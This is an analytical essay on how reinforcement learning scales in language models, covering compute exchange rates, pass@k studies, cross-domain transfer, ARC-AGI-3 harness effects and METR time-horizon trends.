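That figure is rounded. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. The second chart, from the launch of o3, has a slightly lower slope. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, or 15.5 points each, so a 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times the compute. Numbers read off a company's launch charts aren't precise enough to distinguish 4,300 from 10,000, but both charts show a gain of around 16 points per tenfold increase.

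Ord's exchange rate implies that ten times as much RL compute is worth about three times as much inference compute. He checked this by comparing o1 with o3, which OpenAI said used about ten times as much RL compute. As expected, o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on tests of programming and science. Ord didn't know how much RL compute GPT-5 had used and assumed another tenfold increase because that fit the result, so this comparison doesn't independently confirm the rate.

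He then extended the comparison to pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that inference compute must grow about 1,000-fold, or three tenfold increases, to match such a jump. By his ratio, RL would need twice as many tenfold increases, which amounts to a millionfold increase in compute. This is the least secure part of his argument, because he multiplies his own rough ratio by another from different systems.

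Even on Ord's figures, scaling RL was cheap while it was a small share of training costs. In his example, RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, so the tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Getting the same benefit from longer reasoning would triple the company's cost each time someone used the model. RL stops being cheap to scale once it costs as much as pretraining. Another tenfold increase then raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much, and the one after that multiplies it by more than 9.

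In his essay, Ord therefore allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability from another tenfold increase in RL compute, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". When he reissued the essay as *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that November, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

### Does the estimate hold up?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of Ord's analysis but objects that the data on RL scaling are thin. I agree, because the two training curves come from one company and use versions of one mathematics contest. On the question of other companies, Ord replied that their models were roughly as good as OpenAI's, so none of them could be scaling much better. But two companies could reach similar results with very different mixes of pretraining, RL and inference.

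An exchange rate between RL and inference compute makes sense only for tasks that either could solve. If a model keeps making the same mistake however long it reasons, more inference cannot replace the training that would correct it. Ord notes that accuracy sometimes levels off below 80% as inference compute grows. Where more RL raises that level, his ratio understates the value of RL. He also attributes much of RL's benefit to teaching models to use much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. A company that wants that benefit has to pay for both the training and the longer reasoning, so his concern about running costs still applies.

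The biggest difficulty in forecasting from o1 and o3 is that training methods improve. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become substantially more compute-efficient since those models, and notes that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a change in numerical precision alone raised one recipe's performance ceiling by 9 points. DeepSeek credited the post-training gains of its September 2026 model to tasks that were more varied and easier to check. The slopes in OpenAI's charts reflect the methods and training tasks of 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since changed both.

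The slope may be shallow partly because rollouts get longer during training. RL's low yield of information per unit of compute can't explain it alone, because a constant inefficiency would shift the whole curve to the right without flattening it. To flatten the curve, the inefficiency has to grow during training, as it does if rollouts keep getting longer. If rollout length rises in proportion to the number of steps completed, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps. Then 100 times the compute provides only 10 times as many steps, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute is halved. Developers could avoid this by limiting rollout length, but longer rollouts also helped raise the ceiling.

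Progress since Ord wrote counts against his most pessimistic claim, that companies "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". By Anthropic's figures, the length of the tasks its models could complete grew eightfold between March 2025 and March 2026. Muse Spark's training scores were still rising steadily with more RL in April 2026. But neither result refutes the 10,000-to-100 ratio. Anthropic's figures don't separate the effects of RL, pretraining, better methods and longer reasoning, and Ord's own charts also show steady gains on a logarithmic scale.

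His cost argument also allows for more progress than its wording suggests. If total training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year and pretraining stays the same size, a developer whose RL compute already matches its pretraining compute could increase its RL compute tenfold in about 13 months, and tenfold again in another 16 or 17. A developer that reached this point in July 2025, as xAI said it had, would then complete Ord's "jump or two" by about the end of 2027. The millionfold increase would take more than eight years of uninterrupted growth, which the supply of chips, power and money probably could not sustain.

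### From compute growth to the yearly gain

The log-linear law makes it possible to turn growth in compute into a pace of progress. If compute grows k-fold a year, it has grown by a factor of k^t after t years. Putting that into the law gives

R = R0 + g × log10(k^t) = R0 + t × g × log10(k)

If a tenfold increase in compute adds g points to the score and compute grows by a factor of k each year, the score rises by g × log10(k) points a year. With the 15.5 points per tenfold increase from the o3 chart and compute growing fivefold a year, that is 15.5 × 0.70, or about 11 points a year.

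Doubling the yearly gain requires squaring the growth factor, because log10(k²) is twice log10(k). To gain 22 points a year instead of 11, compute has to grow 25-fold a year instead of fivefold. Doubling the gain again the next year would require 625-fold growth. Over three years of such doubling, compute would grow by a factor of 5 × 25 × 625, or about 78,000, compared with 125 if it grew fivefold each year. The developer in the earlier example, whose RL compute grows fiftyfold in one year, would gain 26 points that year and 11 a year once growth returned to fivefold.

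If algorithms improve at a steady rate, the yearly gain is larger but stays constant. With the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues assume, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the gain is about 18 points a year.

With an S-curve, g changes during training even if nobody changes the method. In the earlier example with B = 1, if compute starts at 1,000 GPU-hours and grows fivefold a year, the score rises by 15 points in the first year, 23 in the second, 13 in the third and 3 in the fourth. A developer can start a new S-curve by training on harder or different problems, where the model is still far below its ceiling. The pace over several years therefore also depends on how quickly developers can find such problems and reliable ways to score them.

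## Is the ability gained general, or limited to what can be checked automatically?

Developers can write automatic checks for mathematics, code and puzzles, but not for most of what people do at work. How much this limits RL depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) describes the AI companies as betting that these skills do carry over. On this view, a model that practises millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of varied environments learns general problem-solving skills, such as how to keep making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. The opposing view is that RL mostly improves a model in the domains it trains on. Some researchers go further and argue that even in those domains, RL only makes the model more reliable at things it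 could already do.

### Can RL solve problems that the base model could not?

An ordinary test score shows how often a single attempt succeeds. To find out which problems a model can solve at all, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

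Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, meaning the model before RL, solves the easier one on 20% of attempts and the harder one on 2%. RL raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

RL quadruples the score on one attempt, yet with 16 attempts the base model does better.

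Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, with versions trained with RL on mathematics problems. On all six mathematics tests, the RL versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Results were similar on coding and visual problems. During a training run of their own, the share of training problems solved on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

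Yue and colleagues concluded that RL steers a model towards solutions it could already produce, so the base model limits what RL can achieve. They contrasted this with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one's reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 in this way scored well above its base model however many attempts they allowed.

With hundreds of attempts, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the AIME 2024 problems they could judge, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six, and the RL version for four of six. On an easier test, the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. So luck doesn't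 explain most of the base models' success, though six contest problems are a very small sample.

Even if reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve, that can make them more useful. Someone with a new problem usually can't tell which one of 256 attempts is correct. Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would need about five billion attempts, on average, to finish once. One that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish on 37% of attempts. Real systems can correct some of their mistakes, so the difference in practice is less extreme, but greater reliability could still make a hopeless task feasible.

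### Longer training and less familiar problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would let a model solve problems its base model could not. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reported that prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng and colleagues, whose own results broadly agree, say that large gains of this kind generally appear where the base model had solved few problems.

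The effect of RL also seems to depend on model size and subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On AIME, the smaller base model overtook its RL version at high k, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the larger one never did. On Zebra Puzzle, a synthetic logic task that pretraining probably covers less well than mathematics, RL widened the range of problems each model could solve. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to the settings for sampling answers.

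Cheng and colleagues found gains and losses within one set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B by RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, then sampled 1,024 attempts at each test problem. BoxNet, the one test below that isn't mathematics, asks for a plan to move coloured boxes to their targets:

| Test and model | One attempt, before and after RL | 1,024 attempts, before and after RL |
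|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90% → 83% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 77% → 83% |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1% → 20.5% | 67% → 60% |
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

The AIME changes at 1,024 attempts are too small to support a conclusion. Each year's contest has 30 problems, and Qwen's loss in one year and gain in the other were two problems each. For three of those four problems, the difference was between no correct attempts and one to three out of 1,024.

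The BoxNet results are much stronger evidence. On one problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded on 749 afterwards, although its RL training was entirely in mathematics. Even if the original success rate was 0.29%, which is about as high as it could plausibly have been given no successes in 1,024 attempts, RL would have raised it about 250-fold.

This still doesn't prove that RL created a new way of solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a model can solve a wider range of problems just by using rare strategies more often. They also classified the strategies each model used in 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. After RL, Qwen used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. A strategy missing from 16 attempts might turn up in 1,024,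 so this result doesn't show whether those strategies were new or just rare. Whether they were new matters less for predicting what a model will do in practice than the jump from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding.

### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Cheng and colleagues also ran the two models on 14 tests outside mathematics. RL on the same mathematics problems improved Qwen on eight of them and Gemma on four. A selection of scores, with one mathematics test for comparison, shows how little the two models agreed:

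| Test | Qwen, before and after RL | Gemma, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

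Qwen's gains in coding, planning and science are evidence against the view that RL helps only in the domain it trains on. But Qwen also did worse on some tasks, and Gemma mostly got worse outside mathematics. Some of these losses look like unwanted behavior rather than missing ability. In one ToolUse example, Qwen made the correct call both before and after RL, but after RL it went on to simulate further interaction and repeat the call, and the grader marked the response wrong.

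Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its score on CodeContests, a programming benchmark, from 23.6% to 30.2%. Its planning score also rose, from 66.1% to 72.1%, but its ToolUse score fell slightly further. Training on a slightly broader set of tasks therefore produced some further transfer, though not to tool use. The companies are betting on training much larger models across thousands of environments, and experiments on one or two subjects can't show whether that works.

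### Tasks that can be checked but not replayed

Patel argues that RL needs tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning developers can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point in a simulator. Current models need a great many attempts because they learn so little from each one.

Patel uses this to explain why computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software and websites, improved more slowly than coding. Success at computer use is often easy to check, since an online order either went through or didn't. But practice is harder to set up. For a coding task, a developer can give each of a thousand copies of a model its own identical copy of a software project. Nobody can send a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular websites and applications, but in June 2026 this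 still took a lot of human labour. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build accurate imitations themselves.

The explanation is plausible, but computer use lagged for other reasons too. Patel notes that models are pretrained on much less high-quality visual data than text, and that video fills their limited working memory faster.

Results on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, are consistent with a lag in mid-2026 but don't show how quickly models caught up. In June 2026, the reported rate of full completion was 20.6%. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's best at computer use, and OpenAI reports that it scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. However, that score includes partial credit. A model that finished seven tenths of every task would score 70% with partial credit and zero on full completion, so the difference between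 the two figures doesn't measure progress.

Patel worries more about work that nobody can replay. A business, a court case or an election campaign happens once, in changing circumstances, and its result may take months or years to arrive. Developers can't rerun it a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. To do such work, a model would need general skills from its training or would have to learn from very little experience. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether RL on checkable tasks can provide those skills.

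Patel sees a hint that the ability can't generalize in a remark by Amodei, who told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel reasons, they are unlikely to carry over from office tasks to founding a company. This evidence is weak, as Patel partly admits, because Amodei was explaining a technical limit on how much text a model handles well, and developers can train on longer contexts.

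### Unfamiliar games

One way to test for general ability is to put a model in an environment it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does this with small grid-based games that have no instructions or stated goal. The model has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. People can solve all of the games.

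When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses OpenAI features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compress long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored above 98% at every reasoning effort from medium to maximum. With the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% over the same range.

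So Astra can work out nearly all of these games when it keeps its earlier reasoning, and the Standard score partly measures how well it plays without that reasoning. But the 99.9% doesn't show how much better Astra is than earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compare that figure with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

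Better memory helped Sol too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official set-up had handicapped the model by discarding its reasoning. Sol scored 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and compression was switched on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, considers such settings fair if they weren't developed for the test and every customer can use them.

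Harnesses built by outsiders made an even bigger difference. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write their theory of each game as a computer program. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. On the 25 public games, this raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness to 99.2%. To measure what each part contributed, they ran the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. It scored 72.9% with the full harness, 58.8% when it had to keep its theory in prose, and 52.4% without the check on each prediction.

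Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that leading models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it. That is partly right, but their harness also supplies a good deal of human-designed scientific method. The public games are also a weaker test, because anyone can study them while building a harness. One entrant in ARC Prize's competition found that scores on public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, 2026).

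Astra also does well on tasks other than coloured grids. Zeng and colleagues tested it on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules in which a few mistakes can end the attempt. At maximum effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and all 21 with their own.

None of these scores isolates the effect of RL, because successive models can also differ in pretraining and in how they use inference compute. A company can train on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3's, which would make the test games more familiar to its models. The games are also ideal for RL in the way Patel describes, because they have a clear win condition, give feedback after every move, and can be restarted as often as a developer likes. A model may therefore learn such a game faster than a person and still have no way to learn how to run a company.

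At the end of October 2026, Astra still had only its two ARC-AGI-3 results from September, and OpenAI had reported no result for it on GDPval, a test built from real work tasks (EconoTimes, 2026). In December, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the newer GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways in *AI #197*. That is one user's impression, but it fits the uneven transfer that Cheng and colleagues measured in much smaller models.

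These systems can reasonably be called general in the sense that they can learn the rules of many unfamiliar environments when feedback is quick and clear. Their progress is uneven, though, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. It is still unknown whether they can handle work that nobody can replay and whose results are slow and ambiguous. Even a steep rise in scores on checkable tasks is only indirect evidence about this.

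## Have measured AI capabilities sped up?

On most broad measures, AI progress sped up around 2024. Whether it has kept accelerating since is much less clear, partly because by spring 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's time-horizon tests, which would otherwise have been the best way to find out.

### What the two main measures count

The ECI draws on 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review of the evidence from spring 2026. Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks.

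In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time doubles with about every five ECI points. By this rule, one point means tasks about 15% longer, and the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mean tasks 16 times as long. The rule applies to software benchmarks, and Naam thinks it badly overstates what models can do in real research.

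METR's time horizon needs no such translation. The version that METR introduced in January 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1, uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest over 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid experienced people to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, which METR (2026) sets out as

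p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's mathematics index. The time horizon is h, because when t equals h the formula gives exactly one half. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

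For 80% success, the term in brackets is 1/4. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly one hour, so its β was a little under 0.6.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each project, so 12 hours is closer to what a new contractor would need than to what an experienced employee would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

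### Doubling times before and after 2024

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. When METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more and longer tasks, the evidence for a speed-up became stronger:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Doublings a year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
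|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 4.1 |

Progress since 2024 was therefore about 2.2 times as fast as the average since 2019 on the new tasks, and 1.8 times as fast on the old ones. Both ratios probably understate the speedup, because the average since 2019 includes the recent, faster years.

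The choice of tasks has a large effect on the estimates. Switching to the new set lowered one estimate for GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

A correction in March 2026 worked in the opposite direction. METR found that a penalty in its curve-fitting had flattened the curves and so inflated the horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. At the January pace, horizons doubled about eight times in 2024 and 2025, so losing a third of a doubling would lengthen the doubling time only from 89 days to about 92.

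Outside checks also suggest that the growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error affected short and long tasks equally, it would change every horizon by the same factor and wouldn't change the growth rate. An error that varied with task length could distort the growth rate, for instance if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

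Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a distortion that does change with task length. In his reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's scale counts both as tenfold gains.

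This matters because models crossed the easy stretch just as progress seemed to speed up. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from nine months later, had a horizon of 57 minutes. That is 3.5 doublings, or one every 2.7 months, though the distortion Fithian found probably exaggerates this pace. Claude Opus 4.5, from another nine months later, reached 320 minutes. These roughly 2.4 further doublings all lie outside the easy stretch, and at one every 3.7 months, they were still nearly twice as fast as the old seven-month trend. The estimates are rough, since METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, but the distortion doesn't seem large enough to explain away the speed-up.

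The ECI shows the change at about the same time. Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend to early 2024, according to Todd. Three models released after that date give a rough idea of whether the pace has increased again:

| Model | Release | ECI | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 17.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 | 16.5 |

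The last score is an outside estimate converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, and Todd thinks it is slightly too high. Even if it is accurate, the index shows no further acceleration between mid-2024 and spring 2026.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Comparing two periods always raises the suspicion that someone chose the dividing date to suit the conclusion. Epoch AI's April 2026 study reduced this problem by letting different curves compete to predict results that they had not yet seen. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The eight curves were:

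| Curve | Score at time t | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Two lines by type of model | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning and other models | constant within each group |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with a new slope after the bend | changes once at most |
| Logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
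| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line already means that task length grows exponentially. The exponential curve would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI repeated the test each time it added another observation to the data used for fitting. The first fit used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI and September 2024 for mathematics. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by the average size of their errors over the six months after each fit. To test how robust each result was, it removed single observations or blocks of days and checked whether a different curve performed best.

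On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line since 2023 predicted clearly worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best across the three measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, the separate lines have an advantage over the smooth curves because they use the knowledge that reasoning models mattered, which a forecaster at the start of 2024 did not have.

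Epoch AI also warns that the dividing line does not isolate a single change. Within a few months, developers began to train models with much more RL, give them more inference compute, and have them write out their reasoning. The study shows that progress sped up when these changes arrived, but not how much each contributed.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the settings where developers have concentrated their RL training. That could explain why no speed-up appeared, and it would suggest that the gains elsewhere are narrower than the ECI implies. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a speed-up could also have gone undetected.

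### One bend or a continuing curve

Suppose that a score rises by 7 points a year for two years and then by 15 points a year for two more. The second column below shows this bent line, and the third shows the quadratic curve that comes closest to its first five values:

| Year | Bent line | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 7 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 14 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 29 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 44 | 44.2 |
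| 5 | 59 | 63.8 |
| 6 | 74 | 86.8 |

Up to year 4, the two never differ by more than 1.4 points, a gap that ordinary scatter between models would easily hide. By year 6, they differ by almost 13 points. If these were ECI points, that gap would correspond to tasks about six times as long, by Naam's rule of thumb.

Epoch AI had the same difficulty with real data. Most of its evidence on reasoning models covered about a year and a half, which was too short to tell the steeper curves apart. One event, the arrival of a new training method, could explain the bent line, while the other curves require a process that keeps increasing the pace. Without independent evidence of such a process, a single change of pace is the simpler explanation for the scores up to April 2026.

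### Where METR's scale runs out

More data on time horizons would help to choose between these curves, but METR's tasks are no longer hard enough. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and others that it usually fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR found that about a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of four.

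A handful of tasks can therefore decide a strong model's result. Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. Almost all the difference came from a few long machine-learning tasks whose solutions are public. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the model is simply good at that type of work.

The shape of the fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its performance improves. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length.

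By February 2026, METR (2026) was describing the suite as nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A measurement above that level shows that a model is very good at these tasks, but it can't show whether the model's horizon is 20 hours or 60, and detecting acceleration requires telling those apart. One of the original study's main authors had already warned, in a January note for METR (2026), that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

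In November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That rules out an obvious slowdown on those tasks but doesn't show whether the doubling time has shortened.

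### Was Mythos the start of something faster?

Mythos made many people in Silicon Valley suspect a second speed-up. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Todd calculated that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. But outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale placed it on the existing trend.

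The two readings conflict less than they seem to. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that both are based on Anthropic's scores, which the outside estimate only converts so that other companies' models can appear on the same chart. Mythos was a big jump for Anthropic, which had been behind, but a much smaller one for the field as a whole. Todd thought the jump was most likely due to chance, or to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests the model was about five times as large.

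He proposed checking whether Mythos reached an 80% time horizon of six hours, as Anthropic's index implied it would. Naam's later copy of METR's chart shows about four hours, well short of the prediction but far above Opus 4.6's one hour, so the result is inconclusive.

Todd's favourite indicator is revenue, because companies have to pay for AI to generate it and nobody can train a model to score well on it. Combined revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Two companies growing at steady rates can produce the same pattern. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company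 makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so growth in their combined revenue would have sped up even if each company's growth rate had stayed the same.

More surprisingly, the price of renting AI chips rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. It had been falling by about 30% a year, as newer chips did more work for the money. The rise could have come from AI work becoming more valuable faster than factories could add chips, or from a temporary shortage after a popular product launch. Todd left both possibilities open.

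### Success half the time, and most of the time

Unsupervised work needs reliability well above 50%, and progress at that level may be faster or slower than progress at 50%. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success on its own tasks, but OpenAI's records of real research work suggest that the two trends can differ.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

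| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula gives a rough time horizon for real research from these figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups. The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, doubling every five months. But the success rate falls more gradually with task length in October than in March, so the slope β drops from 1.0 to about 0.66. The 80% horizon therefore rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

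This calculation uses only two groups of tasks, and its 80% figures extrapolate to tasks far shorter than any in the table. But Naam reaches a similar figure from OpenAI's fuller data. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, he estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on the ECI and METR's trend are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and that the gap for OpenAI widened between June and October.

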